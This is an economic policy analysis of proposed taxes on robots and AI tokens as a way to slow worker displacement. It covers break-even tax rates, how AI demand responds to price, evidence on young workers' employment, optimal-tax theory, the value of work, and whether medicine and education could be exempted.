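He judges the two taxes by different standards. In the $50,000 example, the worker costs $3,022 more after tax than either a robot or an AI subscription. If that gap justifies a tax on robots, it also justifies one on AI services.

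His objection about displacement also applies to robots. A robot may handle material too hot for a person to touch, or work in a growing factory that hasn't laid anyone off. The number of robots is a better sign of lost jobs than the number of tokens, because robots do a narrower range of things, but it is still a rough one.

His argument about collection is stronger, though less so if the tax is a percentage of what customers pay. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services and collect the money from the seller at checkout. They accept that a tax on purchased AI could encourage companies to develop their own. But they suggest that if the rate is low, companies that merely use AI as a tool are unlikely to do so, because development is expensive. Downloading a free model is much cheaper, so expense is less likely to stop companies from avoiding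 the tax that way. Faivre and Cen also suggest adding a tax on data centers, which would cover some of the AI use that no customer pays for directly.

The best reply to Etzioni is that the robot tax he would sign tomorrow would do nothing about the job losses he describes. He cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, compared with 15% a year earlier. The software that does this kind of work isn't a robot under ISO's definition or any ordinary one, so a robot tax wouldn't apply to it.

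Etzioni recommends something broader than a robot tax: he wants Congress to equalize the tax treatment of labor and capital, then spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who move to lower-paid jobs. For robots, Congress could do part of this by slowing the write-off. A subscription to an AI service has no special write-off to slow, so Congress would have to either tax the subscription or cut the payroll tax on workers, which would raise no money to spend.

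## Whether the taxes would slow the replacement of workers

Gates says the tax would slow the rush away from human labor "a little". A tax of a few percent can save a job only when the machine and the worker cost nearly the same, which is not the case in Gates's example.

### The break-even tax

Suppose a machine can do a worker's job equally well. The company saves money by replacing the worker if:

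m × (1 + t) < w × (1 + p)

Here m is the machine's cost before the tax, t is the tax rate on it, w is the wage and p is the employer's payroll tax rate, 7.65%. The company can deduct both costs from its profits, so corporate tax shrinks both sides equally and doesn't affect the choice. The saving disappears when the two sides are equal, which happens at a tax rate of:

t = w × (1 + p) / m − 1

Gates worries about a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With payroll tax, the worker costs the company $21.53 an hour, so the robot saves it $11.53. A tax on the robot would have to exceed 115% of the robot's cost to remove that saving. Payroll tax accounts for only $1.53 of the saving, so the robot would still cost half as much as the worker if Congress abolished payroll tax.

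The table adds two versions of the $50,000 office job, one where AI use costs $5,000 a year and one where it costs $52,000.

| | Robot | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost with payroll tax | $21.53 an hour | $53,825 a year | $53,825 a year |
| Machine's cost | $10 an hour | $5,000 a year | $52,000 a year |
| Saving with no tax on the machine | $11.53 | $48,825 | $1,825 |
| Tax rate that removes the saving | 115% | 977% | 3.5% |
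| Saving with a 5% tax | $11.03 | $48,575 | None (a $775 loss) |

A 5% tax on AI would keep a company from replacing an office worker only if the AI cost nearly as much as the worker. If the AI were much cheaper, the company would keep more than 99% of its saving after the tax and would still replace the worker.

A 5% tax protects a $50,000 job only if the machine would cost between $51,262 and $53,825 a year before tax. A 10% tax lowers the bottom of that range to $48,932. Gates later suggested charging both halves of FICA on a machine's work, which would add $7,650 to its annual cost and protect the job if the machine cost more than $46,175 before tax. The company with the $5,000 AI bill would still save $41,175 by replacing the worker.

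A per-unit tax has the same problem. The 40-person call center in the earlier example used 150 million tokens for each worker it replaced, which cost $1,500 at GPT-6 Astra's input price. If those workers earned $50,000, the tax would have to reach about $349 per million tokens to save their jobs, nearly 700 times the maximum Mark Cuban proposed. At that rate, the calculus class with the AI tutor would owe about $188,000 a year.

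### What the rule leaves out

Companies pay for more than the AI itself. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, from MIT FutureTech, gives the example of a bank that wants a chatbot to replace its customer service staff. The bank first has to adapt a model to its own data and arrange the computing power to run it. If few customers use the chatbot, the savings may not cover these costs, even if AI handles each question more cheaply than a person.

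Suppose that setting up the $5,000 AI system costs $60,000, spread over five years. Suppose also that a colleague who costs as much as the replaced worker spends a fifth of their time checking its output, and that its mistakes cost another $6,000 a year. The system then costs $33,765 a year in total, and the company's saving falls from $48,825 to $20,060.

These extra costs protect some jobs even without a tax, but they don't make a token tax much more effective, because the tax applies only to the $5,000 spent on tokens. The tax would have to reach 401% to remove the remaining saving. Even if the other costs rose until the company saved only $1,825, a 5% token tax would add $250 and the company would still replace the worker. A small token tax therefore changes the company's decision only if the job is close to break-even and tokens make up most of the cost.

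Setup costs also matter less to large companies. The $60,000 comes to $300 per job each year when it is spread over 40 jobs instead of one. A tax is therefore more likely to change a small business's decision.

The break-even rule treats each job as all or nothing, but companies usually automate some tasks before others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this with a formula for the share of tasks that each company automates:

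α = (s − τ − ℓ/N) / k

s is the saving on a task, τ is the tax on automating it, and k measures how quickly the cost of automating rises as the company moves on to harder tasks. ℓ is the spending that businesses lose when displaced workers have less money, and N is the number of companies that share the loss. With many companies, ℓ/N is close to zero, so a tax equal to 10% of the saving reduces automation by 10%.

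This makes a tax look more useful, since it always stops some automation. But the tax still has to be large relative to the saving. Given the savings in the table, reducing automation by 10% would take a tax of about 12% on the robot or 98% on the cheap AI.

AI also supports some jobs. If a company employs an analyst who is worth her salary only because she uses $5,000 of AI a year, a 10% token tax makes her $500 more expensive to employ. The tax would discourage this use of AI as much as using AI to replace a worker.

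### How AI use responds to price

A tax would raise prices at every provider at once, so its effect depends on how total AI use responds, not on how customers switch between providers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied open-source models that several providers sell at different prices through OpenRouter. When a provider's price was 1% higher, it sold about 1.1% fewer tokens. Many of the customers it lost probably bought the same model from another provider, and OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market to respond substantially less, at least in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, because companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

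*Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives a lower estimate, based on customers who connect their own software to Claude. Among otherwise similar tasks, customers used Claude 0.29% less for those that cost 1% more. By that estimate, a 10% tax would reduce AI use by about 3%. The report compares different tasks, not the same task before and after a price change, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

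Buyers also seem willing to pay a lot for quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but accounted for only about 25% of the tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, likewise found that total demand responds little to price, but that users differ. Companies pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists and developers' automated systems switch to cheaper models. A token tax might therefore reduce hobby projects more than the replacement of workers. A company that pays $5,000 for an AI system to do a $50,000 job would likely keep doing so after a price rise.

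None of these studies measured hiring. A company may buy fewer tokens because it kept a worker or because it shortened its prompts. The closest evidence on hiring concerns robots in South Korea. Faivre and Cen describe the country's cut in its automation credit as a potentially cost-effective way to create jobs, but the overall change in employment was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What has happened to young workers

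The 19% employment gap that Etzioni cites comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, then compared employment across the groups by workers' age.

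Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The 19% figure comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. It measures how far employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen behind that of others their age, not the share of them who lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

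The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not in the second. This is some of the best evidence that AI caused the decline, because a general slowdown in hiring wouldn't obviously follow that pattern. The difference is also a problem for a token tax, which would charge both kinds of use alike.

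Education may explain part of the gap. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with a college degree, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt the job market for young graduates. But AI may also hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. If so, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

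Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. However, exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, the same three economists say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

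Other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Those drops began in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to fully explain them.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign that AI had raised unemployment in this group. They used a government survey to study 22-to-25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because their unemployment always rises in summer, the study compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment hadn't jumped, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

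The two findings can both be true. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a store, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. She may earn much less than she would have as a programmer.

The latest national figures show no mass job losses, but they aren't strong. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. The rate fell because the labor force shrank by about a million while the number of people with jobs barely changed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

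Few workers say AI has cost them a job. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. These percentages represent few people (3% is about 38). Workers also may not know why they were let go, and they can't report losing a job that a company never offered them.

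### Jobs that companies never advertise

Etzioni wrote in GeekWire that the damage from AI is coming in the form of jobs that employers never post, and the ADP data support his claim. A tax based on a replaced worker's pay would not cover these jobs, because nobody was replaced.

A token tax doesn't need to identify a replaced worker, but it may still do little to slow replacement. Suppose a senior programmer uses an extra $2,000 of AI a year to do the work that a new graduate would have done for $50,000. A 10% tax adds $200, bringing the cost of the AI to $2,200, while hiring the graduate costs $53,825 including payroll tax. A company might also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year. Until then, it would use no extra tokens and pay no extra tax.

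It also costs companies less to skip a new hire than to replace an existing employee, because they don't owe severance pay or lose someone who knows the business. A tax too small to save an experienced worker's job would therefore be even less likely to create one for a beginner.

Congress could instead make beginners cheaper to hire. Waiving the employer's payroll tax would save the company $3,825 on the graduate, far more than the $200 token tax. That wouldn't close a gap of more than $50,000, but it could help where the costs are closer. It also wouldn't penalize companies whose employees use AI to do their jobs better.

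### Delay or prevention

When machines get cheaper every year, a percentage tax delays replacement instead of preventing it. Suppose a machine's cost has just fallen to that of the worker. With a 10% tax, the company waits until the cost has fallen by another 9%. If the cost falls by a fraction d each year and wages stay the same, the delay in years is:

ln(1 + t) / −ln(1 − d)

| Tax | Cost falls 10% a year | Cost halves every year | Cost falls 32-fold a year |
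|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 4 weeks | 5 days |
| 10% | 11 months | 7 weeks | 10 days |
| 100% | 6.6 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |

The last column uses Demirer and colleagues' finding that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. The total cost of replacing a worker falls more slowly, because supervision and setup don't get cheaper as quickly as tokens. But the tax applies only to tokens, so it also adds less to the total cost.

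The delay could be zero if AI improves in jumps. If today's models can't do a job at any price and next month's model can do it for $5,000 a year, the cost never passes through the range in which a 10% tax makes a difference.

A tax on robots could delay replacement longer than a tax on tokens, because robot prices have fallen more slowly. Suppose the 55-year-old construction worker in Gates's example earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. If robots come to cost the same as he does and then get 10% cheaper each year, a 10% tax keeps him employed for another 11 months. That is worth about $36,000 in wages if he would never have found another job, or $9,000 if he could have found one at $15 an hour.

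The tax would have to be 254% to keep him employed until he retires at 67. A 37% tax would be enough for a 64-year-old colleague. The same three-year delay would leave a 25-year-old with decades of work ahead, though it would give her time to train for something else.

*The AI Layoff Trap* cites a 2022 study by Guerreiro and colleagues in which the best robot tax falls to zero over time, because displaced workers retire and new workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. This supports a temporary tax that starts before robots are much cheaper than people. If Congress waits until a robot costs $10 an hour, a 10% tax would raise the cost only to $11, which is too little to delay the replacement of workers.

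Gates doesn't expect AI to slow down. Hutchinson quotes him as saying that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI advances worldwide, but that geopolitical and economic incentives make one unlikely. But he told Axios that Human Reserved could temporarily protect people such as older manufacturing workers, and that society could phase AI into some occupations over years or decades. Such a rule could cover a particular occupation until its older workers retire, however cheap the machines became. A tax would have to be very high to do the same, and it would also apply to every other user of the same robots or tokens.

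## The efficiency objection and the value of work

Gates concedes that his tax would make the economy less efficient, but says critics overlook the value of work. The critics rely mainly on a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. According to the theorem, governments should tax what people earn and buy, but not the things companies use in production.

### The case against taxing machines

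An economy has production efficiency when it can't make more of one thing without making less of another. A tax on robots can prevent that efficiency. Suppose a robot can pack boxes for $48,000 a year and a human packer costs $50,000. A 10% tax raises the robot's cost to $52,800, so the company keeps the packer. The boxes get packed either way. But without the tax, the packer could have produced $50,000 worth of something else, while the robot would have used only $48,000 worth of parts, power and engineers' time. The economy loses $2,000 a year, and the government collects nothing because the company never buys the robot.

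The objection to Gates's tax has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots and tokens are mostly intermediate goods, which companies use to make other things.
2. A tax on an intermediate good pushes companies toward costlier ways of producing, so the economy makes less in total.
3. The government can help people who lose from automation at least as well by taxing income and spending, which doesn't interfere with how companies produce.
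4. The government should therefore leave robots and tokens untaxed and share out the larger total.

Lawrence Summers relied on the third premise when he attacked Gates's first robot tax proposal in 2017. He wanted society to enjoy the extra output from robots and protect displaced workers with ordinary taxes and transfers. He also asked why Gates had singled out robots, when boarding-pass kiosks and mobile banking save labor too. He called the tax "protectionism against progress" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Robert Seamans of New York University said that a robot tax would reduce hiring where robots and workers complement each other.

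Albrecht applies the same reasoning to computing power. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use it, so a tax would raise the cost of each. He borrows Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of such a tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. He also cites a second theorem, by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, against taxing capital in the long run. If investors can easily move their money elsewhere, they respond to the tax by building fewer data centers, and workers with fewer tools earn less.

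His objection is strongest for tokens that companies buy. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, an excerpt from a New York Times column, explains Lockwood's view that a government should tax the use of ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to build an advertising campaign. Albrecht notes that a compute tax with that exemption is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. It would be more efficient, but it would no longer apply when a company buys AI to replace its clerks, which is the purchase Gates most wants to discourage.

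### When a tax on machines can help

The third premise is the weakest. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains that the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem assumes a government with enough separate taxes to affect every relative price. Such a government could tax a packer and an engineer at different rates even when they earn the same amount. Real tax systems don't do this, partly because the government sees people's incomes but not what kind of work they could do.

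This limits how generous the government can be. If it gives a lot of support to packers who earn $30,000, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn $30,000 and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between their hourly wages, so the engineer must work longer to earn $30,000 and has less reason to cut back. The government can then give the packers more support. The best tax balances this benefit against the lost output.

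In the 2020 revision of the paper, the tax ends once today's routine workers retire. The government would have to commit to this in advance, because each later government would be tempted to keep taxing robots to help whoever was doing routine work at the time.

Rebelo and colleagues reject one of Gates's reasons for the tax. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace.

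*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) justifies a robot tax in the same way, but calculates the rate from evidence on wages rather than from a detailed model of production. Its main evidence is a study of the US from 1990 to 2007, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. The April 2022 draft put the best tax at 3.8% to 6.4% of a robot's value. The range in the published version is 1% to 3.7%, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), which also quotes Werning's view that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best rate may fall as automation spreads, because one more robot has less effect on wages where robots are already common.

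Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that if a robot tax makes wages more equal, the income tax can discourage work less. But adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible gain, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. In the published article, the best policy is a subsidy while robots are expensive, which turns into a tax as they get cheaper, whereas in an earlier version (Thuemmel 2018) the tax became negligible as they got cheaper. Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?* reported in 2019 that Thuemmel didn't recommend a robot tax because its benefits were negligible.

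*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) presents a newer model in which the best tax on both robots and AI is zero. In that model, taxing consumption and giving the money to displaced workers does more good. But the model compares only the economy's long-run positions before and after automation, and leaves out the decades in between, when a temporary tax would be most useful.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue for taxing automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers lose income at once and recover some of it only as they retrain and find new jobs. Many can't borrow enough to get by until then, so a dollar this year is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. Companies deciding when to automate don't take this into account. A tax that delays some automation leaves workers with more income when they need it most.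 If Beraja and Zorzi are right, a small temporary tax makes the economy more efficient, and Gates may have conceded too much to the efficiency objection.

| Study | Best tax on machines | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038 | Until today's routine workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% | No set end, but may fall as robots spread |
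| Thuemmel | A subsidy at first, then a tax | Depends on robot prices |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | Close to zero by year 25 |
| *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* | Zero | Not applicable |

Even the economists who favor a robot tax want a small one. Rebelo and colleagues estimate that the tax system already taxed robots at about 1.8% after the 2017 tax law. Their 2.2% rate for the decade from 2028 is only 0.4 percentage points higher, and their 0.6% rate for the following decade would be a cut from 1.8%.

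Beraja and Zorzi find that a tax of this size slows automation, so that half of it takes 22 years to happen instead of 16. But they matched their model to changes in US wages since 1980. AI prices fall much faster than the cost of earlier machines did, so the same tax would probably delay automation by far less.

These models also mostly concern machines that replace routine workers. If AI first replaces well-paid office workers, it may itself narrow the pay gap that the robot tax is meant to reduce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that the government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. Beraja and Zorzi's argument doesn't depend on which workers lose out, as long as they are short of cash, so it could apply to a young programmer with student debt as well as to a packer.

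In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Representative Greg Casar said his token tax bill would start with a low tax and raise it if AI causes significant job losses. Rebelo and colleagues recommend roughly the reverse, a tax that is highest at the start and then fades.

### Customers who lose their jobs

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas give a different reason for a tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, and a company that lays them off loses only a small part of the spending they cut.

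In their illustrative case, a worker earns $50,000 and AI can do the job for $15,000, so the company saves $35,000 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, leaving a loss of $35,000. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $17,500 in sales. With 100 similar companies in the industry, the one that made the layoff loses only $175 of that.

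Each company therefore automates, whatever the others do. If there are many competitors, they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. Workers lose wages, and owners too would be better off if all the companies automated less. An agreement to automate less wouldn't hold, because each company would do better by breaking it.

Falk and Tsoukalas also examine other remedies. A universal basic income supports spending, but it doesn't change what a company saves by automating. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision to automate either, since it takes the same share of profit whether or not the company automates. Retraining, which raises the income of displaced workers, and giving workers a share of profits both reduce the problem. In the model, only a tax on each automated task solves it completely.

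That tax would be far larger than those in the table. With many competitors, it equals the full $17,500 in lost sales, or about 117% of what the AI costs. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which few do unless "industry" means a large part of the economy. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on those products. If they spent some, the problem would remain, but the justified tax would presumably be smaller.

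The result also reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Companies would then automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses in earnings.

### What losing work costs beyond pay

Gates calls employment a key source of "dignity and social connection." Standard economic models can leave out this value because they treat work as a burden that people accept for the pay. But employers already take some of it into account, because someone who likes a job will often do it for less, which makes that person cheaper relative to a machine.

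Gates's $20-an-hour worker, however, would have to accept about $9.30 an hour to cost the same as a robot at $10 an hour, and many states' minimum wages are higher than that. Employers also have little reason to consider what a layoff does to the worker's family and town.

Gates writes that factory closures contribute to opioid deaths in parts of the US. He probably has in mind a study by Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2020. Using data from 1999 to 2016, they compared 29 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants that closed with 83 near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid deaths had risen by 8.6 more per 100,000 working-age adults than in the other counties, an increase the researchers put at about 85%.

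The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them had probably never worked at the plant, which suggests that losing the prospect of a good job can also do harm. That matters for AI because it so far seems to have reduced hiring of young people more than it has caused layoffs. But a plant closure is sudden and concentrated in one place, and it can also put suppliers out of business and reduce local tax revenue. The closures also happened during an opioid epidemic, so the same number of job losses elsewhere might cause far fewer deaths.

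In a 2009 paper, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the employment records of individual Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for years, death rates in the year after displacement were 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, they were still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

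### Work, income or status

Neither study shows that work itself protects people, because displaced workers also lose income. Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose more among workers whose earnings fell further. If lost income causes most of the harm, the government could prevent much of it with cash payments and leave companies free to automate.

An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of money. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues (2022) divided 745 people into three groups. One group received paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third was a comparison group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone. Two-thirds of the people with jobs said they would be willing to keep working for no pay.

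This is the best evidence here for Gates's view, but the setting is extreme. The refugees had few other ways to fill their time, and an American with friends, hobbies and a decent income might miss a job much less.

Two German studies suggest that status also matters. In 2010, Andreas Knabe, Steffen Rätzel and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, but their days were about as pleasant, partly because they spent the time on things they enjoyed more than working. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, when they still had no job but nobody expected them to have one.

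If status explains most of the harm, more widespread joblessness from AI might lessen it. The refugee experiment suggests that some harm would remain, since few people in the camps had regular jobs. So Gates's claim that work has value beyond pay seems right, though nobody has a reliable estimate of that value for an American office worker.

A job that survives because of a tax could keep much of this value. The employer still wants the worker, and nobody needs to know that the job would have been automated without the tax. The refugees benefited from jobs that researchers had created for an experiment, which are surely more artificial.

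But the tax usually only delays replacement, and the worker may spend the extra months worrying about losing the job. The delay could still help a town by spreading layoffs over a longer period.

### How little is "a little"?

The efficiency loss from saving a job depends on what the worker would otherwise have done. Suppose the $50,000 office worker, who costs $53,825 with payroll tax, would have found another job after being replaced and produced just as much there. Keeping the old job then costs the economy $53,825 minus the cost of the machine.

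| Tax | Machine costs at which the job survives | Most output lost per job saved, per year | Average loss if machine costs are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $51,262 to $53,825 | $2,563 | $1,282 |
| 10% | $48,932 to $53,825 | $4,893 | $2,447 |
| 100% | $26,913 to $53,825 | $26,913 | $13,456 |

A 100% tax saves 5.5 times as many jobs as a 10% tax, but each job saved costs 5.5 times as much on average, so the total loss is about 30 times as large. Albrecht makes the same point when he says that the loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. "A little inefficiency" is therefore a fair description of a 10% tax, but not of one high enough to let workers compete with Gates's $10 robot.

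If a year of life is worth $100,000, a low value by the standards of US regulators, the 1 to 1.5 years of life lost per worker in the Pennsylvania study are worth $100,000 to $150,000. That is at least 20 times the maximum annual cost of saving a job with a 10% tax. A loss that large would justify the tax if the tax prevented displacement permanently, but not if it only delayed displacement by a few months at a time. Some of the harm comes from lost income, which the government could replace directly.

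If the worker would otherwise have stayed unemployed, then without the tax the economy spends around $50,000 a year on a machine to do work that a person was available to do. Keeping the worker is then inefficient only if the worker's free time is worth more than the machine costs. It easily could be if a robot costs $10 an hour, but it probably isn't worth $50,000 a year, especially if being out of work makes the worker miserable.

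The tax would also reduce uses of AI that replace no workers. Economists estimate the resulting loss as half the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1%), times the square of the tax rate, times the amount spent. With Anthropic's preliminary elasticity of 0.29, a 10% tax would cause a loss of about $1.5 million for every $1 billion of AI spending and raise about $97 million. With the elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues measured for individual providers, the loss would be $5.5 million.

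Slower growth could cost much more. If AI would add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, and the tax cut that gain by a tenth, the economy would be about 1.5% smaller after 30 years than without the tax. Gates says faster innovation will make the inefficiency affordable, but that argument is weaker if the tax slows innovation.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the costs are small and mostly fall on people who keep their jobs. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations 0.08%. If each person spends $50,000 a year, a displaced worker gains $400, another worker loses $95, and someone who starts work later loses $40. Overall, welfare rises by 0.20%.

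### Paying for work directly

If the benefit comes from people having jobs, a government could subsidize wages instead of taxing machines. For the $50,000 office worker, a subsidy of $3,825 would help the employer as much as waiving its payroll tax. Unlike a tax on AI, a subsidy that applied equally to all employers would be consistent with the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem, under which governments can tax or subsidize people's work as long as they don't favor one way of producing over another.

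The subsidy is expensive, though, because the government usually can't tell which jobs are at risk. If it pays $3,825 a year for each of 100 workers to save five jobs, it spends $76,500 a year per job saved. Some of the money would also go to higher pay rather than more jobs. Most of the subsidy goes to workers, so it isn't wasted the way lost output is, but the government has to raise other taxes to pay for it, and those taxes also reduce efficiency.

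Paying only displaced workers would be cheaper. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the government would need to spend about $20,000 per displaced worker on wage supplements, or $20 billion for a million workers, to help them as much as the automation tax they model. The total for all the workers in their model would be far more than the US has budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for people who lose jobs to imports. A tax on machines could cover part of that cost, so Congress might reasonably combine the two.

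The US has tried a version of this. Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, which replaced part of the pay they lost when they took a lower-paid job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones and found that the insurance got people back to work sooner.

Suppose the $50,000 worker takes a $35,000 job and the government pays half the difference for two years. That costs $15,000, while the new job brings in about $17,700 in income and payroll tax over the same period. The insurance pays for itself if the worker would otherwise have stayed unemployed. If the worker would have taken the job anyway, it costs the government the full $15,000, though it still replaces part of the worker's lost income.

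Wage insurance offers nothing to a graduate who never had a job to lose, so beginners would need a separate hiring subsidy. Wage insurance also protects employment rather than a particular occupation. The 55-year-old construction worker would get help moving to a job at an elder care facility, a change Gates doubts he would find fulfilling.

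## Whether medicine and education can be spared

Gates wants the tax to exempt "purely beneficial uses" of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. Congress could base the exemption on who buys the AI, what they use it for, or whether it puts anyone out of work. None of these rules cleanly separates helpful AI from AI that replaces workers, because the same AI often does both. Wages make up much of the cost of medicine and education, so AI often makes them cheaper by doing work that used to need paid staff.

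### Three possible exemptions

The simplest rule is to exempt certain buyers. The tax office would keep a list of hospitals and schools, and AI companies would not charge them the tax. Many US states already exempt nonprofit hospitals and schools from sales tax. The token tax bill in Congress, H.R. 10044, also excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

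The tax office wouldn't need to know what a hospital does with its AI, so the exemption would cover marketing as well as medicine. It would also favor hospitals that do their own billing over those that hire a billing company, which would have to pay the tax. The billing company could avoid the tax by asking the hospital to buy the tokens and share its account. A software company might open a small school and buy all its AI through the school.

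An exemption based on use would require the tax office to know the purpose of each request, which a token count doesn't show. Inspectors could read a sample of prompts, but a hospital's prompts contain patient records. AI companies would more likely sell separate, tax-free products for medicine and teaching. A customer could then buy the medical product for ordinary office work, since a model that summarizes patient notes can also summarize invoices.

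European tax law already distinguishes automated teaching from teaching by a person. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011) classes online teaching as an electronic service if it is automated and needs little or no human involvement. Lessons that use the internet only to connect a teacher and student don't count. The rule shows that lawmakers can classify teaching by how much a person takes part, though it isn't an exemption. If Congress used the same distinction to tax only automated teaching, the tax would apply to AI tutors, the cheap education Gates wants to protect.

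If an exemption depended on whether AI had displaced workers, the tax office would need to know how many people a company would have employed without AI. Payroll records show that people left, but not why. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax could treat AI that displaces workers differently from AI that helps them, but warn that displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth. A company could avoid the tax by not replacing people who leave, or by moving the work to a new subsidiary that never employed anyone.

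### Four hard cases

| Case | Exempt by buyer? | Exempt by use? | Exempt by displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital replaces its billing clerks | Yes | No, because billing isn't treatment | No |
| A tutoring company replaces its tutors | Only if it counts as a school | Yes | No |
| A drug firm uses AI instead of hiring junior chemists | No | Yes, if research counts as medicine | Probably, because nobody lost a job |
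| A bank adds a chatbot that answers questions about medical insurance | No | Unclear | Yes, if no employee did this before |

No case gets the same answer under all three rules. The hospital could also argue that cheaper billing makes treatment cheaper, but it could argue the same about its laundry and parking lot. The bank's chatbot might help a customer check whether her policy covers an operation, then sell her a more expensive policy. If the chatbot qualified as medical, the bank would have a reason to route its other customer service through it.

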